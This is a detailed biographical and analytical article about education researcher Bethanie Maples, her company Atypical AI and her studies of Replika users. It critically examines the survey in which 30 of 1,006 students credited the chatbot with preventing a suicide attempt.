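# Bethanie Maples: Stanford education research, the Replika study and Atypical AI

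## From Auckland and Google X to research on AI companions at Stanford

Bethanie Maples, who also publishes as Bethanie Drake-Maples, is a New Zealand technologist and education researcher. She worked at Google AI and at X (formerly Google X), a laboratory for speculative projects, then began a doctorate at Stanford University's Graduate School of Education, and in 2023 founded the education company Atypical AI. Most public discussion of her work concerns a survey of 1,006 students who used the chatbot app Replika. Thirty of them wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, and researchers have since argued over how much weight to give such answers.

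Replika is an AI companion, a chatbot meant for friendship, romance or company rather than for tasks. Maples's papers use the term "intelligent social agent" for such chatbots. Recent AI companions run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. They can therefore hold open-ended conversations, while older chatbots followed a script. The company Luka makes Replika and, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), markets it as an "AI friend".

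### Teaching, startups and Google

In *Bethanie Maples*, an undated Stanford Graduate School of Education interview from her doctoral years, Maples recalls starting a nonprofit straight out of high school and teaching inner-city youths. She says she has wanted to use her technical experience in education ever since. She names neither the nonprofit nor the city. She credits William Toole, a teacher at a Steiner school in Austin, Texas, with much of her interest in learning. Her official biography, in ASU+GSV Summit's *Bethanie Drake-Maples*, also lists teaching in low-income communities in Uganda, India and Mexico, without dates.

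Maples took a science degree and an arts degree together at the University of Auckland. As a student she joined Spark, the business school's entrepreneurship programme (now called Velocity), according to *Bethanie Maples*, the university's alumni profile from October 2023. She helps run a study tour that brings selected Auckland students to Silicon Valley.

The years between Auckland and Google are the least documented. The ASU+GSV Summit biography describes Maples as a co-founder of a natural language processing startup and a senior executive who took companies "from new to IPO". *Bethanie Drake-Maples, Founder and CEO*, a page from the Southeast Asian Ministers of Education Organization (SEAMEO), has nearly the same wording, so the two pages amount to one source. Neither names a company or gives a year. The University of Auckland mentions "many years as an executive" working on machine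 learning, but names no employer before Google.

*Bethanie Maples*, an automatically compiled profile on me.sh, lists a period as senior adviser at Aera Technology, a business-software firm. This is at best a lead, because the profile doesn't link Aera to the startup or to the company that went public. The profile also places research at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence before the job at Google, which is hard to reconcile with Maples's account of applying for the doctorate while at X.

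Maples's time at Google is better documented. The University of Auckland reports that she spent five years at Google AI and X and worked on the AI inside Google Classroom, the company's software for setting and collecting schoolwork. At X she led what she calls an early "moonshot" team. X uses the word for a project with a small chance of a very large result. She does not say what the team was trying to build.

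During the same period she advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares students' knowledge of mathematics, reading and science across countries. Maples told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that she sat on the OECD's education technology advisory group and worked on strategy for the PISA science exam. Her exact role in the exam work is unclear. The University of Oxford Department of Education's *Sibel Erduran appointed to the PISA 2024 Science Framework* describes a "Strategic Visioning Expert Group" for the science test, which sounds like the group she worked with, but the announcement covers only Oxford's appointee.

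### Roy Pea, PeopleMap and the doctorate

In 2017, Maples met Roy Pea, a professor at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. Pea works in the learning sciences, the study of how people learn and how to design tools and settings that help them. Maples remembers that he walked her around the campus at that first meeting and told her its history. He later became her co-author, and she names him first among the people who inspired her to pursue advanced study in education.

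Maples's first Stanford degree was a master's in education. For the final project, she and two other students built PeopleMap, a web application for people who struggle to describe their skills outside their present job or industry (Forshaw, Maples and Rosas, 2018). It used whatever text was available about a person to infer the skills they had gained from experience, then drew those skills as a map. The students argued that people who understand their own skills go on to train more and apply for more jobs, and a wider range of them. Maples, who calls the project PeopleMap AI, says it was also for employers who wanted to match people to vacancies or retraining. The students report successful pilots within Stanford but give no figures, so it is impossible to tell how accurate the maps were or whether anyone found work through them.

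PeopleMap has more in common with Maples's later research than its subject suggests. A program analyzed people's own words and gave them a picture of themselves that they were supposed to learn from. A few years later, users of AI companions described much the same experience to Maples, although nobody had designed the product for it.

Maples told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that Stanford had rejected her "plenty of times", and she credits her eventual admission to narrowing her question. Her doctoral programme, Learning Sciences and Technology Design, trains researchers who both study learning and build tools for it. She described her topic as the emergence of strong personal AI agents and their effect on how people think. She worked with technology platforms and large language models to develop and test AI tutors and learning companions. She did research in several Stanford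 laboratories, including the human-computer interaction group, and held a graduate fellowship at the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

It is unclear whether she has finished the doctorate. Stanford's page lists a master's degree and the two Auckland degrees, but gives the PhD only as her programme. The Org's *Bethanie Drake-Maples*, an undated directory entry, describes her as still pursuing it, and the official biography does not list the degree. Only me.sh describes her as already having a PhD, and its account of the rest of her career gives little reason to prefer it over the other sources.

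### From AI tutors to AI companions

Maples researches AI tutors and also studies loneliness. In *What's the future of AI relationships?*, a March episode of his podcast, the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025) asked her how she had started. She said science fiction had left her wondering what relationship people would have with AI and what they would want from it. When she arrived at Stanford, she started to think about what the most advanced language models would make possible. She looked at the companies already in the market and asked, "where's the data". She wanted to get out of the laboratory and talk to people who were having the most interesting experiences with the technology.

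Those people were using AI companions. Maples told Eagleman that these products are distinctive because people have no practical reason to use them. The agent serves as a peer or as entertainment, and the user decides what the relationship will be. One person may treat the same Replika as a best friend, journal, tutor and sexual partner. This made the apps something like a natural experiment for someone who studies learning, since large numbers of people were choosing to have long conversations with a machine without a teacher telling them to.

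She also argued that people used to an AI companion that will discuss anything will not easily accept a tutor that keeps to one narrow subject. Her estimate that a billion people engage with AI companions "in some way" calls for some caution. She based it largely on about 700 million reported downloads of XiaoIce, an AI companion that Microsoft developed for the Chinese market, and downloads include people who tried the app only once.

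Maples told Eagleman that people often start using an AI companion during a change in their lives, such as a breakup, a move to a new city or the start of college, when they have lost the support they used to have. A study of what they learned from the app could therefore hardly ignore their loneliness.

### The "mirrors" chapter

The first published result was a 2023 book chapter, *Learning from Intelligent Social Agents as Social and Intellectual Mirrors*. For the chapter, Maples, Pea and David Markowitz of the University of Oregon interviewed 27 Replika users about how the app had affected them socially, emotionally and intellectually. Pea was also one of the book's three editors.

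Maples and colleagues were partly asking an old question about how technology affects human contact. The displacement hypothesis is that time spent with a new medium replaces human contact and leaves people lonelier. The stimulation hypothesis is that the medium leads people to more human contact. A third view is that the technology is a "waystation", where a lonely person finds some relief and then returns to other people. The researchers also wanted to know whether users' beliefs about what Replika was affected what they got out of it.

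At that time, Replika was a phone app with a free basic version. It took typed or dictated messages and was meant to grow gradually more like its user. In 2020 Luka became one of OpenAI's first partners, and the two companies adapted OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 to Replika conversations. A second system picked suitable replies from a stock of phrases that people had checked in advance. In 2021 Replika switched entirely to a generative model, which composes every reply afresh. This model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set in training, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Luka reported that its model nevertheless had a higher share of sessions counted as positive than OpenAI's did. That share measures whether users enjoyed the conversation, so it is weak evidence of how the model would answer someone in danger.

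Replika's administrators emailed the invitations. Fifteen men and twelve women took part, unpaid, all adults who had used the app for more than a month. Maples interviewed each of them herself, by phone or online, from a list of 15 questions. Participants then filled in three standard questionnaires on the support they could expect from other people, their loneliness, and the number of daily hassles in their lives. The researchers analysed the interviews with the constant comparative method, drawing categories from the transcripts instead of fixing them beforehand. The first ten interviews produced 51 categories. Maples condensed these into 27 themes, her co-authors helped refine them, and the team then applied them to all the interviews.

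On the loneliness questionnaire, 81% of participants qualified as lonely, and 93% said in conversation that they were. Also, 81% reported more than 30 daily hassles, the threshold for above-average stress, and 60% felt rejected by society or by other people. When asked why they had downloaded Replika, 85% mentioned a change in their lives.

More participants said that Replika stimulated their human relationships than said that it displaced them. Twelve (44%) reported only improvements in their relationships with other people, for instance because they talked more openly. Three described only displacement, and one of them said that Replika had "replaced a lot of my friends". Nine reported both effects: they told Replika some things they would otherwise have told a person, but also got on better with the people around them. The remaining three noticed no clear change.

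The title comes from the most common way of using the app. Maples and colleagues use "mirror" to mean that a person talks to Replika to see their own thoughts, feelings or manner from outside. Of the 27 participants, 21 used it this way. Some compared it to a diary that answers back, and others tried to put their own personality into it. One participant noticed while chatting that they wanted to talk only about themselves, and concluded, "I was just like the people I hated". The participant said other people became easier to understand after that. Maples gave Eagleman a more everyday example, in which students rehearse a conversation with an agent playing their teacher and find that their questions are less stupid than they feared.

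In the chapter, about 89% of participants said they had learned something through Replika, mostly about themselves or how people communicate, although only 19% had downloaded it to change or develop themselves. Users' beliefs about what Replika was seemed to matter more than their reasons for starting to use it. People with a deep emotional tie to Replika as a separate friend or lover were more prone to displacement, while those who came for intellectual stimulation more often found that their human relationships improved.

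Suicide comes up only briefly in the study. Three men connected the emotional support they got from Replika with getting through depression or with suicide prevention. One recalled that Replika had detected he was doing badly and sent him a link to counselling, which persuaded him that he should try counselling again. The researchers had not set out to study suicide, and three recollections cannot establish an effect, but these accounts are an early form of the result Maples later became known for.

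The interviews are good evidence that people use an AI companion in these ways and that some of them value it highly, but poor evidence of how common any of this is. Replika's own administrators invited people who had used the app for at least a month, so the sample probably missed anyone who quit early because it bored, upset or harmed them. There was no comparison group, and Maples interviewed each participant only once, so a person whose life was already improving might well have given Replika the credit. With 27 participants, a single answer changes a percentage by almost four points. Maples and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and self-selected.

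The chapter makes a bolder claim about philosophy, presenting its results as "a robust demonstration" of the extended mind theory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed the theory in 1998, argued that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can form part of a person's mind. The interviews show that people describe Replika as an extension of themselves, but this doesn't demonstrate the theory. Someone who rejects it could accept every word of the transcripts and still believe that the mind is confined to the head.

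Later research is less positive but does not overturn the earlier findings. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), another interview study, all the Replika users reported marked mental health benefits, and one woman credited the app with helping her out of years of social withdrawal. But a third of all the users in the study, which also included people who relied on ChatGPT, had suffered more serious distress from their conversations with AI. Loneliness may be part of the explanation. El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026) reports a Stanford study of more than 1,100 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. People with few social ties who used it for emotional support had worse psychological well-being. The association could run in either direction, since unhappy people have more reason to look for support.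 Still, the 2023 sample was made up of the same sort of people, and most of them told Maples that Replika did them good.

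## Founding Atypical AI and the case for changing assessment

Maples launched Atypical AI in March 2023, the same year the chapter on Replika users appeared. She told the University of Auckland that she wanted to "move fast and do science-aligned but also edgy things". In her interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education, she said the arrival of generative AI had convinced her to spend the next few years building technology platforms, and that she might join a university faculty later. She had once expected to work for the OECD or UNESCO, but had come to think that companies and nonprofits could do more.

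Maples stayed at Stanford when she founded Atypical AI. Biographies from January 2024 and April 2025 list her as both the company's chief executive and a Stanford graduate fellow. The company later came up in a dispute over whether she had a competing interest in the Replika study, meaning a financial or other tie that could influence the research or appear to.

### Money and people

Atypical AI raised US$4 million in a pre-seed round, usually a startup's first money from outside investors. Founder Lodge's startup database entry, *Atypical AI*, dates the round to 23 August 2023. The University of Auckland says the same sum backed the launch in March, so some investors may have committed months before the announcement. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, named five of the investors: Ascend, 568Cap, Bloomberg Beta, Accelerator Venture Capital and SNR. Kirby Winfield, who runs Ascend,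 said he hoped the company would bring about teaching tailored to each child.

The University of Auckland says that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, joined the board of Atypical AI. It does not say when, and GeekWire's report on the funding does not mention Zilis.

The first engineers came from consumer software. Ryan Bruels, the founding head of engineering, had spent six years at Apple, directed emerging technology at Starbucks and worked as a vice president at Knock, a property technology company. Jay Jones, the lead full stack engineer, had co-founded two app development companies with Bruels. The company was based in San Francisco but worked remotely, and Bruels planned to hire a small team around Seattle. Aimee Johnson, a former chief marketing officer of Zillow Group, advised the company.

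James Genone brought experience in education. According to ASU+GSV Summit's *James Genone*, he was head of product and operations at Atypical AI and had been a professor at Minerva University and a vice president at Minerva Project. He has since left Atypical AI and is now senior vice chancellor for learning strategy at Northeastern University, according to *James Genone* in AI in Learning, a newsletter at Northeastern, which lists the company among his earlier employers but doesn't say when he left.

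### What the company set out to build

Atypical AI describes itself as an "artificial intelligence & learning science lab" that works on personalised tutoring, teaching and the measurement of student success. The company's listing on the events platform Swapcard, *Atypical AI*, repeats this wording, which is too general to show what a teacher or student would use.

Ben Kornell and Alex Sarlin, the hosts of the podcast EdTech Insiders, discussed the funding in 2023. Kornell said that Maples was building a large language model for education, with versions for students and educators, and that several applications could run on it. The first would be for assessment. Kornell thought this was a brilliant place to start because a company that can measure learning can then work backward to how it should support students.

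Atypical AI's undated job advertisement, *AI Engineer (Sr/Lead)*, suggests that the company was building on other people's language models, which is less ambitious than creating a new one. The advertisement mentions "our large language model", but it asks for experience with GPT and other existing models and for good judgement about when to fine-tune one (train it further on selected examples). It also shows that the work was at an early stage, since the new engineer would build the "foundational platforms" for everything else.

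Kornell and Sarlin disagreed about whether a general platform would appeal to schools. Sarlin thought it might be enough to make language models safe and easy to use in a classroom, because they could already do so much. Kornell replied that schools buy technology when it solves one narrow problem. He said districts bought Chromebooks by the thousand because staff could lock them down for a week of standardised tests, and only later found other uses for them. By that reasoning, assessment was a sensible first product, since every school has to do it. Kornell also expected all the companies in this market to end up competing, and warned that technical founders would need colleagues who knew how to sell to schools.

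It is unclear how far Atypical AI got. The company, GeekWire and the University of Auckland name no finished product, customer, pilot or evaluation in their accounts of its work. It may have tested software privately with schools, but no results are publicly known.

No later funding has been found either. Employbl's *Atypical AI Funding & Investors*, an undated database entry, lists only the original US$4 million. The company may have raised more, because such databases miss private deals and the job advertisement calls the company "seed-stage", which normally means one step beyond pre-seed. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Education Advisory Board* (2025) still described Maples as founder and chief executive in April 2025. The company's status since then is unclear.

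### The argument about assessment

Maples set out her views on assessment most fully in the University of Auckland profile. She expects AI to change assessment more than any other part of education. She calls the essay that a student writes alone and hands in "completely dead". A teacher can judge a student by such an essay only if the student wrote it. Maples says teachers must now assume that a machine wrote part of it and assess the student differently.

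Banning AI at school does not solve this problem. New York City and Los Angeles have paused AI in their classrooms, according to EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026). Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media, an organisation that tests AI chatbots for their effects on children, supports the pause. But in her organisation's survey of teenagers, more than half of those whose school had blocked an AI tool then used it on a personal device. They were not necessarily cheating, but a teacher who sets an essay for homework can hardly rely on the block to prevent students from using AI.

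Still, Maples's point applies only to work that nobody supervises. Teachers can assess students without AI by having them write by hand in class or defend an essay aloud, though both take a lot of the teacher's time.

Maples also thinks that ordinary grading fails many learners. Schools have given everyone the same test because they lacked the time and money to do anything else, and she believes AI can remove that limit. Her example is a child who is off sick for a week, falls behind in maths and gets a bad mark. The child decides that they are not a "math person", and may react to maths with fear for the rest of their life. (Maples speaks of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear.)

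The example is plausible, but it depends on several steps, and many children miss a week of school without developing a lasting fear. Maples says only that the fear "may" follow and does not estimate how often. The obvious remedy does not require AI. Someone notices the absence, teaches the missed material and postpones the test. The case for AI here is that a teacher with 150 students may not notice one child's missing week, while software that follows each student's work could detect it every time.

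The University of Auckland profile goes further and suggests fitting assessments to a student's circumstances, progress, and mental and emotional state. Grades show students how they are doing, but universities and employers also use them to compare students, and that comparison becomes weaker as tests become more individual. This is a problem for personalised final exams but not for personalised practice. Privacy is also a concern, because a test that responds to a student's mood has to collect information about it. Maples told Stanford that she was interested in "affective state sensing", technology that tries to detect how a person feels, but neither interview discusses who would hold the data.

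She also wants assessment to become more social. She thinks an AI system should help organise learning among students, teachers and the wider community, and that universities should encourage apprenticeships and shared working spaces. She expects institutions that keep the old methods to be "plagued" by cheating.

### Grading the grader

Maples's most concrete proposal is that students analyse the grade an AI has given an essay. Suppose a history class receives an essay on the causes of the First World War, the marking criteria, and an AI's grade of 14 out of 20 with comments. The students have to decide whether the essay deserves 14. To do this well, they must understand the criteria, read the essay closely, and know enough history to see that the AI has, say, rewarded a fluent paragraph that gets the alliances wrong. If they then debate the grade in groups, each student has to give reasons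 that the others can challenge.

The exercise would therefore test judgement, subject knowledge and healthy scepticism towards AI output that sounds confident. It would be a much weaker test of writing, because students would not have to find something to argue, choose the evidence and put it in order. These tasks pose difficulties that criticising a finished essay does not, and many people who can spot a weak argument cannot do them well.

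The exercise also has practical weaknesses. If the AI's grade is right, a careful student and a lazy one may both answer "I agree", so the teacher would need to mix in some wrongly graded essays without revealing which they are. The AI's grade may also influence students' own, which the teacher could counter by having them write theirs down first. Group discussion can hide a student who contributes nothing. If students do the analysis at home, they can ask a chatbot to write it, which brings back the problem Maples wants to solve. The exercise looks useful in a classroom with some writing alongside it, but it can't replace the essay altogether.

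### How well does personalisation work?

Maples's argument assumes that AI makes it easy to fit schoolwork to each student. A study led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University bears on this assumption. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* (2026) reports that seven middle school maths teachers, with 521 students between them, used ChatGPT to rewrite word problems around their students' interests. The teachers asked ChatGPT about video-game streamers and popular snacks, then repeatedly had to correct what it produced. A problem about video games in general did not work, but one about a single named game did. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (2026) describes one error, in which ChatGPT proposed Minecraft, a game made of square blocks, for a lesson on circles.

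These teachers were changing only the story around a sum. Maples has in mind assessments that take account of what a student has missed and how the student feels. Mistakes in those assessments would be harder to spot and could lower the student's grade. The study suggests that teachers would still have to check the results, so they may save less time than she hopes. It included only seven teachers and examined the work of personalising problems. To show that students learn more from personalised problems, researchers would have to compare students who got them with similar students who got ordinary ones.

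Even a much larger study needs a comparison group. Penn GSE, the University of Pennsylvania's education school, quotes the researcher Seiji Isotani on an experiment that followed 500,000 students for a year and found a significant improvement in their writing. Isotani later designed AI tools for schools with poor internet access. Most students write better after another year of school, though, so the experiment supports the technology only to the extent that these students improved more than students who didn't use it.

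Companies that sell AI to schools seldom offer evidence of this kind. Apfel reports in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (2026) that EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, looked at 10 vendors and found that only one included third-party evidence that its AI features improved educational outcomes. Atypical AI's lack of a published evaluation is therefore not unusual. But Maples says her company grounds its products in learning science, so it is fair to expect more evidence from it than from most.

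### Advisory work since 2023

The University of Auckland reports that Maples has also advised UNESCO and philanthropic foundations, without giving dates or naming the foundations. Her best-documented appointment is to the education advisory board of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2024) announced the six-member board on 16 December 2024. Other members included Richard Culatta, who runs the education association ISTE+ASCD, and the student privacy lawyer Amelia Vance.

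The board advises on AI in education, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative announced it together with two tools for software developers. Knowledge Graph links AI systems to curricula, state academic standards and research on learning. Evaluators checks their output against a rubric that literacy specialists wrote, starting with whether a text is at the right reading level. Maples's classroom exercise also involves checking a machine's work against explicit criteria. In September 2025 the initiative renamed its education work Learning Commons (2025).

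On 10 June 2025 Maples spoke at an Oxford seminar for graduate students in philosophy and computer science, alongside Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute. The University of Oxford's *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Seminar* (2025) lists her affiliation as Stanford and does not mention Atypical AI or a post at the Cosmos Institute. It also calls her "Dr", which is some evidence that she had finished her doctorate by then. Her presentation, "Designing for Human Autonomy in an Age of AI", appeared on the reading list next to a chapter by Alexis de Tocqueville about a mild despotism that spares people the trouble of thinking. A tutor that always has the answer ready, or an AI companion that is always there to talk, could have the same effect.

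## The survey of 1,006 student users of Replika

Maples collected the data for her best-known study in late 2021, more than a year before she founded Atypical AI. *npj Mental Health Research* published the results on 22 January 2024. The study, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), examined how and why students used AI companions, and what came of it. Her co-authors were Merve Cerit, Aditya Vishwanath and Roy Pea, all of Stanford's Graduate School of Education. The 27 interviews in the "mirrors" chapter had revealed several ways of using Replika, but they were too few to show how common each was.

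### Recruitment and questions

The researchers recruited participants at random by email from a list of Replika users. Participants had to be students, be at least 18 years old and have used the app for more than a month. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and everyone who finished it received a $20 gift card. About three quarters of the 1,006 participants were in the United States. Most earned less than $40,000 a year, and the largest group earned less than $20,000. In a later reply to critics, reproduced in *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026) on the technology blog The Luddite, the researchers described the sample as 50% male, 37% female and 13% other.

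Even with random invitations, the sample may not be representative, because people chose whether to answer. The article does not report how many people received the email, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* adds that one user posted on Reddit an invitation sent by Replika itself. People who liked the app were probably more willing to spend an hour on a survey about it, although the gift card may have attracted some who cared less. As with the interviews, the one-month condition excluded anyone who quickly stopped using the app.

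Participants filled in two standard questionnaires. The De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale measures emotional loneliness (the lack of a close bond) and social loneliness (the lack of a wider circle). The Interpersonal Support Evaluation List, or ISEL, measures how much help people believe they could get from others. Participants could also answer 13 optional open questions about what was happening in their lives, what they believed Replika was, how connected they felt to it, and what they thought had come from using it. One of these was about the app's effect on their relationships with other people.

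The researchers sorted the open answers into categories, or codes, so they could count them. They began with the answers of ten participants, compared their schemes, cut about a hundred codes to 50, and each tried the new list on ten more participants. Maples then proposed a list of 30, which each researcher applied to another twenty participants before the team settled on a final version. After 400 responses, she suggested three more codes, and the team applied those to all participants.

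As a check, the researchers scored a further 35 participants on the 21 codes that appear in the paper, and they report agreement between coders above 80% for every code. This is reassuring for common answers but is weak evidence of reliability for rare ones. If two coders each marked a random 3% of participants as saved from suicide, they would still agree about 94% of the time, because both would nearly always mark "no". A random set of 35 participants would also contain only about one of the thirty people who credited Replika with preventing a suicide attempt, and about a third of such sets would contain none. The researchers do not specify in the article whether the 80% figure corrects for agreement by chance. However, a plain statement that Replika prevented a suicide needs less interpretation than most answers.

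### Replika in late 2021

At the time of the survey, students could talk to Replika by text or voice, or in augmented and virtual reality. They chose its name, gender and clothing, and could vote its replies up or down. Luka had not programmed it to start therapeutic or intimate relationships. Some of its conversation followed prepared paths that included questions about the user's life, preferences and memories. A generative model produced the rest.

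Replika also had material for people in distress. Clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley, had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, which grew into a library of 10,000 phrases. If a user raised a therapy-related subject, Replika could listen and ask open-ended questions in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people examine and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Keywords related to depression, suicidal thoughts or plans, or abuse triggered an immediate referral to human help, such as the US crisis hotline. Maples and colleagues stress that therapy was not a key service of the app and that Luka included these features as a precaution.

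These details make it harder to explain how Replika might have helped. A student who typed that they wanted to die might have received a generated reply, a psychologist's script, a hotline number, or all three. The survey cannot separate their effects, and it did not test how reliably the referrals worked. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a later review of research on chatbots and suicide, describes a test of other apps in which 29 commercial chatbots were given simulated crises. None responded adequately, and failure to give emergency contacts was among the most common faults.

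Which model the students used is also uncertain. Maples and colleagues write that Replika trained its model together with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, long after the students had answered the survey. In the "mirrors" chapter, Maples had reported that Replika moved in 2021 to a generative model far smaller than GPT-3. The term "GPT3-enabled" in the paper's title may therefore be a poor description of what the students were using.

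### Lonely, but with people to turn to

On the loneliness scale, 90% of participants counted as lonely, and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. The researchers compare the 90% with 53% of American college students in a survey by the American College Health Association. Differences between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but it is large enough that Replika's student users were probably lonelier than most. This does not show that Replika made them lonely, and Maples and colleagues say they do not know whether loneliness first drew these students to the app.

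Yet 90% also had medium to high scores for perceived social support. The two results are compatible because the scales measure different things. A student may have parents who would lend them money and a flatmate who would drive them to hospital, but nobody they want to talk to at night. Some participants may also have been thinking of Replika when they answered the questions about support. The researchers also raise the possibility that using Replika made some people feel better supported, and suggest experiments to test it.

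Only 7% of participants mentioned feelings of depression. Maples and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the sample was not depressed but going through a transition or chronically lonely. This inference is risky because the article names no depression questionnaire. Even of the 30 people who said Replika had kept them from attempting suicide, 23 were not counted as reporting depression. It is more likely that many depressed participants never mentioned it.

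### The four outcomes

The researchers sorted the benefits people described into four outcomes and arranged them on a rough scale from weakest to strongest:

- **Outcome 1, a friend or companion:** 501 people (49.8%) valued Replika because it was always available, did not judge them or was good to talk to. Many of them also described less anxiety.
- **Outcome 2, therapeutic conversation:** 18.1% used it to work through emotions or problems, much as they might with a therapist.
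- **Outcome 3, a change in their lives:** 23.6% described acting or thinking differently, for instance by handling stress in a relationship better.
- **Outcome 4, suicide prevention:** 30 people (3.0%) said Replika had contributed directly to their not attempting suicide.

The categories overlap. A quarter of participants described more than one outcome and 38.1% described exactly one. The other 36.7% reported no positive outcome, a large share for people who had kept the app for over a month. Some of them may have benefited without writing about it. Of the 501 people in the first category, 272 mentioned companionship as the only benefit.

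Negative comments were few. One participant felt dependent on Replika for their mental health, two were uncomfortable with its sexual conversations, and five thought that charging for upgrades could make its mental health support unaffordable for some people. The researchers found no clear pattern of harm but called for more research on it. However, their scale of outcomes did not include harm, and they discuss the loss of human contact separately. About 80 participants reported such a loss, many more than made any of the other complaints.

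### Stimulation and displacement

The survey returned to the two rival hypotheses from the interviews, that a technology leads people to more human contact (stimulation) or replaces it (displacement). Both hypotheses predate AI companions. Researchers in the 1990s feared that the internet was pulling people away from family and friends, while later work on preadolescents and adolescents linked online conversation to closer friendships. The interviews had shown that both effects can occur in the same person.

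Excluding the thirty who reported Outcome 4, 23% of participants said Replika had stimulated their human relationships and 8% said it had displaced them, a ratio of nearly three to one. The other 69% reported neither effect. Many of them may have noticed no change, but if about 22% of them had lost human contact without saying so, and none had gained any, the two effects would have been equally common. People are also bad at reporting displacement, because it is hard to notice a friendship that never formed.

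Studies that follow people over time are less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) examined Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less human interaction, which in turn predicted lower well-being. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* measured students three times. Students who felt supported by a chatbot were less lonely later, but feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Real-life support strengthened the benefit and weakened the risk.

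Experiments can go further than the survey because researchers decide who uses the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. People who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, describes displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the population. The survey's result is consistent with this. Replika may help some people's friendships and harm others', but a count of volunteered answers cannot establish the balance between the two.

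### The group of thirty

Maples and colleagues call the 30 people who reported Outcome 4 the Selected Group and compare them with the other 976. One of the 30 wrote that Replika had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" at least once, and possibly more often. The Selected Group tended to be younger than the others, and a higher proportion were full-time students. They were no lonelier and felt about as well supported.

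| | Group of thirty | Other 976 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported feelings of depression | 7 (23%) | 59 (6%) |
| Replika stimulated human relationships | 37% | 23% |
| Replika displaced human relationships | 13% | 8% |
| Reported neither effect | 50% | 69% |
| Correlation between loneliness and perceived support | −0.60 | −0.34 |

The difference in depression is among the best supported. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a probability of about 0.002 that chance alone would produce a gap this large. Fourteen of the thirty described therapeutic conversations with Replika, a much higher share than among the others. Twenty described companionship, which was also common among the others. Seven reported all four outcomes, and four reported only that Replika had prevented a suicide attempt.

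Other differences are less certain. The researchers emphasise that this group experienced more stimulation, but 37% of thirty people is only 11. A standard test of the gap between 37% and 23% gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This means that if the two groups were really alike, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. A test of the gap between the correlations gives a similar p-value. The thirty also reported more displacement, so they may have had more to say about their relationships in general.

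Most of the 1,006 participants held several beliefs about Replika at once, with 90% seeing it as human-like, 81% as an intelligence and 62% as software. The group of thirty was as likely as the rest to recognise it as software but more likely to see it as an intelligence (p = 0.020) or as human-like (p = 0.006). Maples and colleagues also report that the thirty were more likely to believe it was an intelligence they respected (t(1004) = 2.22, p = 0.013).

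That last p-value doesn't match the paper's stated method. The researchers say they used two-tailed tests, which allow for a difference in either direction. A t-value of 2.22 with 1,004 degrees of freedom has a two-tailed p-value of about 0.027. The published 0.013 is the one-tailed value, which counts only differences in the direction observed. The two-tailed value is still below 0.05, so the error doesn't reverse the conclusion, but it halves the p-value and makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

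A larger concern is the number of comparisons, because with enough of them, some p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the researchers compared the groups on all 21 codes, the threshold would be about 0.0024. The differences in depression and therapeutic conversation would still be significant, but none of the differences in belief would.

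Even if the difference in belief is real, its cause is unclear. People who see Replika as human-like may accept more help from it, or people who think it saved their life may come to see it as human-like. The thirty may also have written longer answers, giving the coders more outcomes and beliefs to find. Comparing answer lengths would test that explanation.

### What the 3% figure can and cannot establish

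Thirty out of 1,006 is 2.98%. If the participants were a random sample from a larger population, the count would vary slightly between samples of the same size. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.0298 × 0.9702 ÷ 1,006, or about 0.54 percentage points. Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.1% to 4.2%, or 21 to 42 people in a survey of this size.

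This interval accounts only for random sampling error. It would be just as narrow even if every unhappy user had ignored the invitation or all thirty had misjudged what kept them alive. More participants would narrow it further without solving either problem.

People who had deleted the app were less likely to take part in the survey, and anyone who had died by suicide could not. The survey could therefore include users who believed Replika had saved them but not those who had died despite using it, which makes the result look better than the full record might.

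The count of thirty could also be too low. These students mentioned suicide without being asked about it, and others may have had the same experience but not mentioned it, especially since many students hide suicidal thoughts. The lack of prompting is still a strength of these accounts, because it makes it less likely that the researchers suggested the idea.

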